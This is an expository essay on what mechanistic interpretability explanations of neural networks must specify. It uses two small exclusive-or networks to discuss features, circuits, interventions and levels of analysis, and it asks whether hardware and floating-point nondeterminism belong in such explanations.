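# What mechanistic interpretability explanations of neural networks must specify

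## What does an explanation in terms of features and circuits say?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how trained neural networks turn inputs into outputs. A neural network is a program made of many simple arithmetic units, and its behaviour depends on numbers set by an automatic training process. People design this process, but in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). A mechanistic explanation tries to describe these mechanisms in terms of features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, and circuits, which are groups of connected parts that compute with those features.

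It is less clear how much such an explanation must contain. It may need to mention the chips the network runs on or the data it was trained on, or it may be complete without either. It also needs evidence, and the same evidence may fit more than one explanation. These questions are easier to approach with some basic vocabulary and a network small enough to write on one line.

### Weights, activations and the forward pass

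A unit in a network multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and one further number (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, relu(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Jurafsky and Martin (2024) introduce networks this way in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* and call the function's output the unit's activation. After training, the weights (a term that usually covers the biases too) stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output.

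Units are arranged in layers, and the layers between input and output are called "hidden". Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), in the chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks*, explain that they are called this because the training data shows what the output layer should produce but not what the other layers should do. The learning algorithm has to determine how to use those layers, so even when researchers understand the task, they still have to discover what the hidden layers do after training.

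Most current language models use an architecture called the transformer. Its main components are attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and blocks of ordinary units, which transform the information at each position. Each component adds its output to a shared running total, called the residual stream, which later components take as input.

### Features, circuits and interventions

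The programme took its present form in March 2020, when Olah, Cammarata and colleagues published *Zoom In*, an essay about an image classifier called InceptionV1. They proposed studying networks part by part, as biologists study cells. They also made three claims, which they labelled speculative: features are the fundamental units of networks, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different networks.

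Their leading example was a family of units that detect curves, each at its own orientation. When they optimised an image to excite one of these units, curves appeared in it. When they rotated an image that excited one unit, that unit gradually stopped firing and its neighbour in the family started. The weights also supported this interpretation, since each detector receives positive weights from simpler curve detectors of similar orientation, laid out along the shape of the curve, and negative weights from detectors of opposing orientation. As a further check, they set all the weights of curve detectors by hand, using only their understanding of the algorithm, and these units behaved much like the originals.

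However, a feature can be spread over several units. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues found no subtle property that these share. Such "polysemantic" units are a serious obstacle because if a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 connections that cannot be considered separately. For this reason, they identified features with directions, meaning weighted combinations of the units in a layer. They suggested that the mixing happens because spreading features over shared units lets a network represent more features than it has units available, which they called superposition.

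One widely used response to the problem is the sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The result is h ≈ a1·f1 + a2·f2 + ..., where h is the list of activations for some input, each f is a feature's direction, and each a is that feature's strength on that input, with most strengths equal to zero. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that the method extracts millions of features from large models, but warn that many of these may be illusory or may play no causal part in what the model does.

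The same survey defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computation. Its nodes are components or features, and its edges are the connections that carry information between them.

Claims about features and circuits are claims about causes, so researchers test them with interventions, which are deliberate changes inside the network. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero. Activation patching replaces an activation with the value it has on another input. Millière and Buckner (2024) describe the philosophical account of causation behind this reasoning in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. On this account, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of its values, while everything else in the system stays fixed. Researchers can routinely hold everything else fixed in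 a neural network, which neuroscientists can rarely do in a brain.

### Two networks for one task

Exclusive-or is a function of two binary inputs that returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. No weighted sum of the inputs can compute it. *Copula Representations and Error Surface Projections for the Exclusive Or Problem* (Freedman, 2019) gives a short proof. Suppose the output were w1·x1 + w2·x2 + w3. The input (0, 0) must give 0, so w3 = 0. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) must give 1, so w2 = 1 and w1 = 1. But (1, 1) must give 0, so w1 + w2 = 0, which contradicts w1 = w2 = 1. The best linear formula returns 0.5 for every input.

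Two hidden units are enough to solve the problem, and there is more than one way to use them. Network A computes

relu(x1 - x2) + relu(x2 - x1),

a formula that appears in *Introduction to Engineering Mathematics and Analysis* (2023) as one of infinitely many solutions. Network B computes

relu(x1 + x2) - 2·relu(x1 + x2 - 1),

which is the worked example in the chapter by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville. The table lists the activations of the two hidden units, the output, and the output after an ablation that sets the second hidden unit to zero.

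| Input (x1, x2) | A: hidden units | A: output | A: output after ablation | B: hidden units | B: output | B: output after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0, 1 | 1 | **0** | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 2, 1 | 0 | **2** |

Both output columns give exclusive-or, but the hidden units compute different things. In network A, one unit responds when only x1 is on and the other when only x2 is on, and the output adds them. In network B, the first unit counts how many inputs are on, and the second responds only when both are on. The output subtracts the second unit twice from the count, which gives 0 when both inputs are on. InceptionV1 does something similar to network A on a larger scale with dog heads. Separate pathways detect heads facing left and heads facing right, and a later unit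 responds to either.

The hidden layers also group the inputs differently. Network A has the same activations for (0, 0) and (1, 1), the two inputs whose answer is 0, while Network B has the same activations for (0, 1) and (1, 0), the two whose answer is 1. A researcher looking for an internal signal that means "both inputs are on" would find one in B's second unit but none in A, because A's hidden layer does not distinguish (1, 1) from (0, 0).

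Ablating the second hidden unit makes the two networks behave differently. Network A then fails on (0, 1), returning 0, while network B still gets that input right but fails on (1, 1), returning 2. Patching also distinguishes them. Suppose each network runs on (1, 1), but with its second hidden unit set to the value it has on (0, 1). That value is 1 in A, where the output rises from 0 to 1, and 0 in B, where the output rises from 0 to 2.

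Even without an intervention, the networks also differ on some inputs outside the original four. At (0.5, 0.5), network A returns 0 and network B returns 1. For inputs between 0 and 1, A computes |x1 - x2| and B computes 1 - |x1 + x2 - 1|. The two functions agree on the edges of this square and differ everywhere inside it, by twice the distance to the nearest edge.

Exclusive-or has no agreed value at (0.5, 0.5), so neither network is making a mistake there. One way to extend it, from Freedman, is to read the inputs as the probabilities of two statements. The probability that exactly one statement is true is then x1 + x2 - 2p, where p is the probability that both are true. For given inputs, p can be anywhere from max(0, x1 + x2 - 1) to min(x1, x2), depending on how the statements are related. The largest possible p gives network A's output, and the smallest gives network B's. At (0.5, 0.5),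 A is therefore right if the statements are always true together, and B is right if they never are. If the statements are independent, the right answer there is 0.5 and both networks are wrong.

Differences of this kind also arise in training. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained relu networks with two hidden units on exclusive-or by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error. From random starting weights, they obtained six distinct networks, which fall into two families. Both families solve the task, but they compute different functions, and their patterns of similarity among hidden activations are nearly uncorrelated.

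### What, how and why

The example separates three questions that are easy to confuse: what the network computes, how it computes it, and why it came to compute it that way. A and B compute the same thing on the four binary inputs but not on the full square, so even the first question needs a stated range of inputs. They differ in how they compute on any range, since one adds up two exclusive cases and the other counts and corrects.

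The word "why" can be misleading because it can ask either how a network computes an output or how the network came to compute that way. "Why did network B return 0 for (1, 1)?" asks how it computes the output, and the answer is that the count was 2 and the second unit subtracted 2. "Why does network B count at all?" asks about origins. In the textbook, the weights were written by hand to make a clear example. The textbook adds that gradient descent could also reach these weights, though its result depends on where it starts. In that case, the answer would mention starting weights, data and a training rule. The forward pass would be identical either way, and so would the explanation of how the network computes exclusive-or.

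Interpretability researchers often borrow a related distinction from the computational neuroscientist David Marr, which Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) set out for language models in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. The computational level covers the problem a system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps the system uses to solve the problem, exactly or approximately. The implementation level covers how a physical system realises those representations and steps. On binary inputs, networks A and B are the same at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that the same algorithmic steps can be implemented on many devices, from mechanical ones to the silicon circuits in a phone, and either network's formula could run on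 any of them.

Specifying the level avoids some pointless disputes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes much of the confusion about whether networks learn the same thing to comparisons that do not distinguish between levels. The question "Do A and B do the same thing?" is a small example of such a comparison.

Marr's levels do not correspond exactly to what, how and why. Analyses at the computational level often start from the training objective, so they answer part of the question about origins. In an example from Ku and colleagues, the language model GPT-4 was asked to count the letters in a list, and its accuracy was 97% when the answer was 30 but 17% when the answer was 29. This is probably because "30" is more common in text and the model learned by predicting text. That explanation makes no claim about any component of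 the model. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), some earlier writers also applied the levels to the learning process, treating the training algorithm as the algorithm to be explained, whereas circuit research studies the trained network.

Circuit explanations aim at the algorithmic level. Ku and colleagues instead place circuits, activation patching and sparse autoencoders at the implementation level, because they treat artificial neurons as the counterpart of biological ones, though they grant that neural networks blur the line between the two levels. Much of this disagreement seems to come from different views of what counts as the physical system. The statement "the second unit of network B responds when both inputs are on" is about representations and steps when compared with a description of a chip, but about where in the network a step takes place when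 compared with the bare recipe "count, then correct". A circuit explanation normally contains both a recipe and a map from the recipe to parts of the network, but the recipe is the main aim. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* argues that without some interpretation, one can only name the activations as the representations and the forward pass as the algorithm, which is uninformative because it is true of every network.

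### What makes an explanation mechanistic

In Millière and Buckner's version of the account used by philosophers of science, a mechanistic explanation identifies the parts of a mechanism, their causal interactions, and the organisation through which they produce the phenomenon, that is, the behaviour to be explained. They contrast this with redescription. One could in principle write out a language model as a single enormous mathematical function, which would be accurate but useless for explaining anything the model does in a particular context. Network B's formula comes close to being the explanation because a reader can see the counting and the correction in it, but this stops being possible long before a network has billions of weights.

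Interpretability researchers use the word "mechanistic" more loosely. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four uses. In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic if it discovers causal mechanisms, at the level of intermediate representations, that explain how a network gets from input to output. In the broad technical sense, any description of a model's internals qualifies. Noticing that the first hidden unit of network B always equals the number of inputs that are on would be mechanistic in the broad sense. To meet the narrow definition, a researcher would have to show that the output depends on that count. Some researchers also require a complete causal path from input to output, which Saphra and Wiegreffe note would exclude most of the early work in the field.

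The other two uses are cultural. The narrow one covers any research from the community that grew up around Olah's work, and the broad one covers all interpretability research, especially on language models. Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier's decision. When the new community turned to language models, an older one had already been studying their internals for years, often with similar methods. Of the four senses, only the narrow technical one sets a condition that an explanation could fail to meet, so it is the useful one for asking what an explanation must specify.

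### One output, one network, many networks

Explanations also differ in how much they cover. Sharkey and colleagues associate an older strand of interpretability with asking why a model made a particular decision, and the mechanistic strand with asking how it solves a general class of problems. Circuit researchers now ask both kinds of question. Barez and colleagues distinguish searching for a circuit for a capability, defined by a dataset of queries, from tracing how features interact to produce the answer to one query.

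A correct explanation of one output can reveal little about the network. On the input (1, 0), networks A and B have the same hidden activations, 1 and 0, and the same output. "The first unit was active, the second was not, and the output followed the first" is true of both. Removing the second unit changes nothing in either network on this input. It takes several inputs to see that one network compares its inputs and the other counts them.

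A claim about a class of networks goes further still. "Relu networks with two hidden units solve exclusive-or by counting" would be a generalisation from network B, and network A is a counterexample. The third claim in *Zoom In*, that similar features and circuits form across models, is also a generalisation of this kind, usually called universality. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors in four families of image classifier, and they described their evidence as anecdotal. They thought that if universality held in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features, but that if it were mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few networks of particular importance to society.

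### Candidates for what an explanation must specify

The account of networks A and B doesn't mention hardware, and a person could run either network with pencil and paper. The account is incomplete if a mechanistic explanation has to describe the physical parts that carry out the computation, but it may be complete if units and weights count as parts.

An explanation in terms of features and circuits also omits training history. That history is clearly part of why a network counts. It is less clear whether it is also part of how the network computes, particularly if what a feature represents depends partly on how the feature arose.

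A and B give the same outputs on all four binary inputs, but a single well-chosen ablation can distinguish them. An explanation might therefore also have to state which interventions support it and which rival explanations they rule out. In a large network, some rival explanations could fit the results of every test that anyone has run.

An explanation may also need to specify its scope, meaning which inputs and which networks it covers. "This network computes exclusive-or" is true of A and B on four inputs, but it doesn't specify their output at (0.5, 0.5). "Networks trained on this task work like this one" is a separate claim that requires evidence from more than one network.

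## Must a mechanistic explanation describe the physical parts?

The explanation of network B describes two hidden units, their weights and the order in which they act, but no transistors. Whether that omission is a defect depends on what a mechanism is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) traces philosophers' current framework, the "new mechanical philosophy", to the years around 2000 and to debates about biology, neuroscience and psychology.

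### Entities, activities and organisation

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) influentially define a mechanism as entities and activities whose organisation produces a phenomenon. Entities are parts, with properties such as location, structure and orientation. Activities are what the parts do, and they have a rate and a duration. The mechanism runs from set-up conditions to a termination condition. Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005) focus on the scientist's task of finding the parts, working out what each one does and determining how they fit together. They call this "explaining why by explaining how". Craver (2007) adds that mechanisms nest, so that a part at one level is itself a mechanism with smaller parts.

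*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) summarises these accounts and argues that neural networks fit them (XAI is explainable AI). In an image classifier, the set-up is the fixed weights and an input image. Small filters then slide over the image, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and pooling layers merge the outputs of neighbouring units. The run terminates when the last layer turns its numbers into a probability for each class. Network B fits the same description, though it is much smaller.

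Two details of the general account bear on whether an explanation must describe hardware. Bechtel and Abrahamsen count something as a part even if scientists have only inferred it from what the system does, so a part need not be visible. Machamer, Darden and Craver hold that explanations end at components that a particular science treats as fundamental or unproblematic, so a neuroscientist can stop at ion channels without explaining quarks.

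### Prediction without explanation

A model can predict a system's behaviour without explaining it. Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, gives the example of Balmer's formula, which predicts the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits but doesn't explain why they have those values. He also mentions two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, which can be used to multiply numbers, though not in the way most people do. Craver distinguishes "how-possibly" models, which describe parts that could produce a phenomenon, from "how-actually" models, which describe the parts that do produce it.

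Network A's formula predicts every output of network B on the four binary inputs, but it is only a how-possibly model of B, because no unit in B responds exclusively to (1, 0).

Kaplan and Craver's *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011) turns this idea into a requirement. A model explains a phenomenon, rather than merely redescribing it, only if there is a plausible mapping from the model's variables to the mechanism's components, activities or organisational features, and from the dependencies among those variables to causal relations in the mechanism.

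The explanation of network B meets this requirement if units count as components. "How many inputs are on" maps to the first hidden unit, "both are on" to the second, and the subtraction to the weight of -2 between the second unit and the output. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose a similar standard for neural networks in general, requiring that the intermediate values an explanation predicts at each layer closely match the network's activations.

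The mapping requirement is that everything in the explanatory model must have a counterpart in the mechanism, but the model need not include everything in the mechanism. Leaving out the chips is therefore a fault only under a stricter requirement.

### The completeness objection

Rabiza finds that stricter demand in Craver's 2007 book. It is a standard of completeness, on which a causal model must give all the causally relevant parts and operations, with no gaps or placeholders. The objection to circuit explanations then goes as follows:

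1. An adequate mechanistic explanation names every part that is causally relevant to the phenomenon.
2. The hardware is causally relevant to a network's outputs.
3. Circuit explanations leave out the hardware.
4. Therefore, circuit explanations are not adequate mechanistic explanations.

The way computers run networks makes the omission look worse. Rabiza notes that a computer usually simulates a network through matrix operations, without a physical node for each unit. (Some neuromorphic chips, which imitate the layout of nerve cells, are an exception.) The computer holds the value of network B's second hidden unit in memory only briefly, and it may use different memory cells on the next run. To be complete in the strict sense, an explanation would also need what the philosopher Marcin Miłkowski calls an "instantiation blueprint", a description of how a particular machine realises the computation.

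The argument is valid only if "hardware" and "causally relevant" keep the same meaning throughout, and both terms are slippery.

"Hardware" is ambiguous because people use the related word "implementation" for two different things. For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, the implementation level, the lowest of Marr's three, includes both the matrix multiplications with the network's weights and the way specialised chips carry them out. Other writers use "implementation" only for processors and memory. Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, calls Marr's scheme a "leaky abstraction" when applied to language models, and holds that anyone who draws a line between the levels must justify it.

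The objection that circuit explanations leave out the hardware depends on what "hardware" means. If it means chips, the objection is true of almost every circuit explanation. If it means weights and matrix operations, the objection is false of network B, whose explanation includes every weight, and partly true of circuits in large models, where researchers describe some components and ignore the rest. The two versions need different answers, and the one about chips is easier to answer.

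### Does the chip make a difference?

The chip is causally relevant to a network's output in one sense. Without power the network produces nothing, and changing the voltages that store a hidden unit's value can change the output. But the cooling fan and the power station are causally relevant in the same sense, and no explanation in biology names every such factor.

The philosopher James Woodward has proposed a narrower notion, conditional irrelevance, that fits this case well. Let E be the effect to be explained, X a set of higher-level variables and Y a set of lower-level ones. Y is conditionally irrelevant to E given X if, once the values of X are fixed, no change to Y compatible with those values would change E. Y may still be a cause of E, but anyone who knows X learns nothing more about E by learning Y.

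For network B, let X be the activations, Y the voltages and E the output. On the input (1, 1), the hidden units have the values 2 and 1, so the output is 2 - 2·1 = 0. A different chip might store these values as different patterns of voltage, but the output would still be 0. If a memory fault turns the second unit's 1 into a 0, the output becomes 2. This fault changes an activation as well as the voltages, and it has the same effect on the output as ablating the second unit. The circuit explanation therefore covers the fault's effect on the output, but it doesn't explain why the memory failed.

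Neither reading of "causally relevant" makes both of the objection's premises plausible. If the phrase covers everything the output depends on in any way, the hardware is relevant, but it is unreasonable to demand that an explanation name every relevant part. If it covers only what makes a difference given the activations, the demand is reasonable, but a chip that works normally isn't relevant.

The chip does explain why the arithmetic comes out right, as a defender of the objection could reply, but that is a separate phenomenon one level down, with its own mechanism, which engineers designed and understand. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, make the general point with nerve cells. One explanation can treat a neuron's firing as a simple activity of a part, and another can explain the firing itself in terms of ion channels. They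 conclude that no single level is uniquely mechanistic, and that lower-level mechanisms aren't automatically more important or more real.

Whether the chip belongs in an explanation also depends on the phenomenon being explained, which it helps to state as a contrast. We can explain why the network returned 0 rather than 2 without mentioning the chip, but we probably can't explain why the answer took a second rather than a millisecond without it. The exceptions Rabiza allows seem to be mostly about speed or performance of this second kind. His examples are a large language model running on a smartphone, and image recognition in an autonomous vehicle whose processor isn't good enough. A correct label is of little use to a car if it arrives too late, so speed is part of what needs explaining in that case.

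Rabiza also concedes that the mechanistic strategy will typically miss effects that arise when software and hardware interact, or when a compiler turns the code into machine instructions. If such effects alter the outputs, the explanation's rules for getting from one activation to the next no longer hold exactly, and the chip is relevant to the explanation.

### Gaps and abstractions

The answer from conditional irrelevance is stronger than the first of Rabiza's two replies to the objection. In that reply, he treats descriptions of neural networks as mechanism sketches, Piccinini and Craver's (2011) term for mechanistic explanations that leave out some structural details.

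On this view, a functional description places weak constraints on the physical structure. For example, if a machine runs network B on binary inputs, whatever implements the first hidden unit needs at least three distinguishable states, because that unit takes the values 0, 1 and 2. Whatever implements the second needs at least two. Rabiza calls such requirements the degrees of freedom that a physical system must have. Mechanical, electronic and magnetic parts can all meet them. He thinks this level of description is enough for explainable AI research, where people often don't need fine-grained physical information to evaluate or improve an algorithm.

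This defence is fairly modest. A sketch is incomplete by definition, and Rabiza accepts that these models lack the causal completeness of a full mechanistic explanation. In effect, he grants the objection's conclusion but replies that it matters little in practice.

But "sketch" may not be the right word for an explanation that omits only the chip. In Craver's account, a sketch has gaps. Scientists sometimes mark these with boxes or question marks, and sometimes hide them behind filler terms such as "activate", "inhibit", "encode", "process" and "represent". If "encode" stands for an unknown process and people forget this, they only think they understand. Interpretability researchers use most of these terms all the time, so they should worry about this.

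However, Craver considers a filler term harmless when scientists can replace it with something they already understand. "The second unit detects that both inputs are on" passes this test because relu(x1 + x2 - 1) can replace it. "Adds" and "multiplies" also pass because textbooks on digital electronics describe circuits that add and multiply. An explanation that leaves out the chip therefore doesn't hide a failure of understanding.

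Several philosophers go further and regard this kind of omission as a virtue. Boone and Piccinini (2016), in *Mechanistic Abstraction*, argue that even ideally complete mechanistic explanations abstract away from some detail. Some abstraction picks out the components, causal powers and organisation that produce a suitably general phenomenon. A transistor conducts electricity, gives off heat and weighs something, but only its switching contributes to a computation. A description of a laptop's chip can't explain why the laptop and a person with a pencil both get 0 from network B on (1, 1), because the person isn't using a chip.

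In *Abstraction and the organization of mechanisms*, Levy and Bechtel (2013) defend a more radical kind of abstraction. They argue that scientists can sometimes set aside the specifics of a mechanism and explain its behaviour by its pattern of causal connections, using tools such as graph theory. They make this claim about one important mode of organisation, and networks A and B show why it wouldn't work in every case. In both networks, each input connects to both hidden units, and both hidden units connect to the output. Without the weights, their graphs are identical, so the graph can't explain why one network compares its inputs and the other counts them. An explanation of these networks can leave out the chip but not the weights, and a general defence of abstraction doesn't settle which details can be left out.

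It is also doubtful that anyone demands strict completeness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver denies being committed to the view that more detail is always better. He points out that his 2006 paper describes ideally complete explanations as often unwieldy, and that scientists leave out details for legitimate pragmatic reasons.

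There is still disagreement about whether including the chip would improve a circuit explanation. If details are omitted only for pragmatic reasons, a circuit explanation is a convenient short version of a longer, better one that includes the chip, whereas if Boone and Piccinini are right, the longer version needn't be better. Their view seems more plausible for the question of why network B returns 0 on (1, 1), to the extent that the voltages are conditionally irrelevant, because adding them would then reveal nothing new about how the output depends on the inputs and activations.

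Part of the dispute may be verbal. Hochstein argues in *Mechanistic Mayhem* that debates about mechanistic explanation often fail to distinguish mechanisms, representations of mechanisms, and the explanations themselves. A computer running network B is a mechanism that contains a chip, but a circuit diagram representing that mechanism can leave out the chip without being false.

### Medium independence

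These replies assume that a description without physical detail can be mechanistic. Some philosophers of computation have questioned this. Computation is medium-independent, meaning that different physical materials can carry out the same computation. But the entities in Machamer, Darden and Craver's definition of a mechanism have locations, structures and orientations.

The philosopher Sabrina Haimovici raised this problem in 2013. A description of a computing system's parts only by their functions is medium-independent, but it seems to lack the structural information that makes an explanation mechanistic. Adding that information makes the description mechanistic but limits it to one kind of device.

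Dimitri Coelho Mollo (2018) argues that a system's functional properties determine which computation it performs, while a mechanistic account of its physical parts explains how it performs that computation. This removes the conflict, but circuits would then seem to belong to the functional side and electronics to the mechanistic side, which would make "mechanistic interpretability" a misnomer.

In his second reply, Rabiza avoids this consequence by arguing that neural networks are functional mechanisms, defined by what they are for. Their entities are medium-independent vehicles, in this case numbers, and their activities are the manipulations of those vehicles. He relies on Piccinini, who applies the same idea to Turing machines that nobody has built. A Turing machine is an imaginary computer in which a device moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. The tape and the device each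 have a function, and their organised activities explain what the machine computes. Rabiza says that a mathematically defined computer relates to a physical one as a triangle in geometry relates to a triangular object.

The comparison also suggests a difficulty, since triangles in geometry don't cause anything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have a similar problem, because they describe neural networks as mathematical objects, specifically deterministic functions, but define mechanistic interpretability as a search for explanations that are causal and "ontic", by which they mean consisting of real, physical entities. They argue that features are real because it would be a miracle if networks predicted so well without representing real structure in the world. Even if that argument works, it doesn't show that a mathematical function is a physical thing with causes and effects.

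The simplest solution is probably to say that circuit explanations are about running networks. When a researcher ablates a unit, something physical changes in a machine, and this changes the output. The explanation describes these events as changes in numbers because that description also holds when the same network runs on another machine.

"Location" must then be read more loosely. The second hidden unit of network B has a fixed place in the network's organisation, after the inputs and before the output, but no fixed place on the chip. Anyone who insists that the parts of a mechanism have fixed physical locations will reject this solution. They would still have to accept that interventions on units have predictable effects, and would deny only that this justifies the word "mechanism".

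### Leaving out weights

The completeness objection is more serious when "implementation" means the weights and matrix operations. Changing a weight usually changes the output for at least some inputs, so an explanation that omits weights may omit something that matters.

Including all of them is easy, but it doesn't help much. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that every network has what they call a "straightforward explanation" for each of its outputs, which is the full trace of the forward pass. For network B and the input (1, 1), the trace is short:

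- First hidden unit: relu(1 + 1) = 2
- Second hidden unit: relu(1 + 1 - 1) = 1
- Output: 2 - 2·1 = 0

The trace has no gaps, and it counts as a formal proof that the network returns 0 on this input. For a network this small, it is also fairly illuminating. But Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, mention GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. At about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, a trace of GPT-3 would contain around 350 billion steps for each token (a word or a piece of one) that the model processes, too many for anyone to learn much from reading it. It would also cover only one input, and the reader would still have to work out which steps mattered and what would have happened on a different input.

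Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that these explanations are typically not good, because they are neither concise nor illuminating. Craver expected the same of ideally complete descriptions in general, since people can't keep track of so many details and interactions at once. So an explanation can be complete at the level of weights and still give people little understanding.

A mechanistic explanation doesn't seem to need to be complete at this level either. Kästner and Crook argue that researchers should look for the functional organisation of complex AI systems, as biologists do with organisms, and needn't explain a model "all the way down" to its parameters. One of their examples is the curve-detecting circuit in InceptionV1, which spans five layers and contains around 50,000 parameters. The researchers who studied it could describe its algorithm in a few sentences. Filters that respond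 to simple edges build lines and early curves, and these combine into curves.

Kästner and Crook also discuss CLIP, a model trained to match images with text from the internet. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. No one had expected this from ordinary reliability testing. Researchers then found units in CLIP that respond to both images and text, and Kästner and Crook argue that knowing about these units makes the mistake easy to explain and predict. The explanation doesn't mention the chip CLIP runs on and mentions hardly any weights.

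Leaving out the chip is still easier to justify in advance than leaving out weights. Engineers design chips to carry out the same arithmetic whichever network they run, so we can generally expect the chip's details not to matter. Nobody designed InceptionV1 so that a few sentences could replace 50,000 parameters, so researchers had to find out whether those details mattered. The strongest evidence is probably the success of the curve detectors whose weights they set by hand, which suggests that the short description kept most of what matters for detecting curves.

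Researchers can partly choose how much detail an explanation includes. Rabiza describes a study in which Anthropic researchers used sparse autoencoders to decompose a 512-unit layer of a small language model into more than 4,000 features. They could make the description coarser or finer by changing how many features the autoencoder learned. A coarse description is a worse explanation if it omits something the phenomenon depends on, but not merely because it is coarse.

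Suppose we explain network B's output as the number of inputs that are on, leaving out the second hidden unit. This is correct for three of the four binary inputs but wrong for (1, 1), where it predicts 2. As an explanation of how network B computes exclusive-or, it has a gap and can fairly be called a "mechanism sketch". If the phenomenon is only what the network does when at most one input is on, the omission is a harmless abstraction because the second unit is always 0.

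## When does the hardware change what a network does?

An explanation can safely leave out the chip only if every properly working chip would produce the same activations from the same weights and input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi seem to assume this. They describe neural networks as deterministic functions and write that interpretability researchers, unlike most scientists, can make exact observations and repeat their experiments perfectly. This is true of the function the weights define, but a computer only approximates that function, and two computers can approximate it differently.

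### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and a separate exponent. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article that the AI company published in September 2025, gives an example with three decimal digits. The exact sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, but three digits can only hold 1250. How much the rounding loses depends on what the computer adds first:

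- (0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20 = 0
- 0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20) = 0.1

Here 1e20 means a 1 followed by twenty zeros. In double precision, neighbouring numbers of that size are 16,384 apart, so adding 0.1 to 1e20 leaves it unchanged. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel before 0.1 is added.

Language models usually run at much lower precision, often in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.008. Suppose a machine rounds every intermediate result in network B to this format. On the input (1, 0.003), the second hidden unit, relu(x1 + x2 - 1), should have an activation of 0.003. The machine gets about that value if it subtracts 1 from x1 first, but if it adds the inputs first, 1.003 rounds to 1 and the activation is 0. The order of operations therefore determines whether the unit is active. This can't happen on the four binary inputs, because every intermediate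 value is a small whole number, which bfloat16 stores exactly.

Large networks lack this protection. Their weighted sums have thousands of terms, most of them fractions, and a graphics processor (GPU) may split one sum among many cores working in parallel.

### Batch size

Servers usually process many users' requests together in a batch. According to Thinking Machines, the size of the batch affects the order in which numbers are added. With a large batch, each core can compute whole sums. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits a single sum among several cores and combines the partial results. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is, even though no information passes between requests.

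Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a version of the language model Qwen3 1,000 times at temperature zero, so the model always picked its most probable next token. In exact arithmetic, all the answers would be the same, but the company got 80 different ones. They agreed for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company replaced the relevant GPU routines with versions that add in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds and the faster of two deterministic versions took 42.

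Researchers disagree about the cause. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attribute variation in the order of addition to the scheduling of parallel threads on the GPU. Thinking Machines replies that no step in the forward pass of a typical language model depends on which core finishes first, and that repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result each time. The Feynman experiment supports Thinking Machines' account, since making the routines independent of batch size was enough to remove all the variation.

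### Type of GPU and precision

Yuan and colleagues also varied the hardware, running four language models on mathematics and programming tests in twelve configurations that combined two types of Nvidia GPU, two or four GPUs at a time, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The models again always picked the most probable token. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, accuracy on a set of 2024 competition problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the configurations in bfloat16. The standard deviation was 5.74 points in float16, which keeps three more binary digits of precision than bfloat16, and zero in the 32-bit format float32.

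The test behind the 9-point figure has only 30 problems, so a single answer moves the score by more than 3 points. On a larger mathematics test, the standard deviation in bfloat16 was about 1 point. The answers varied far more than the scores. Over 90% of the problems on that test produced different text in different configurations in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in float32.

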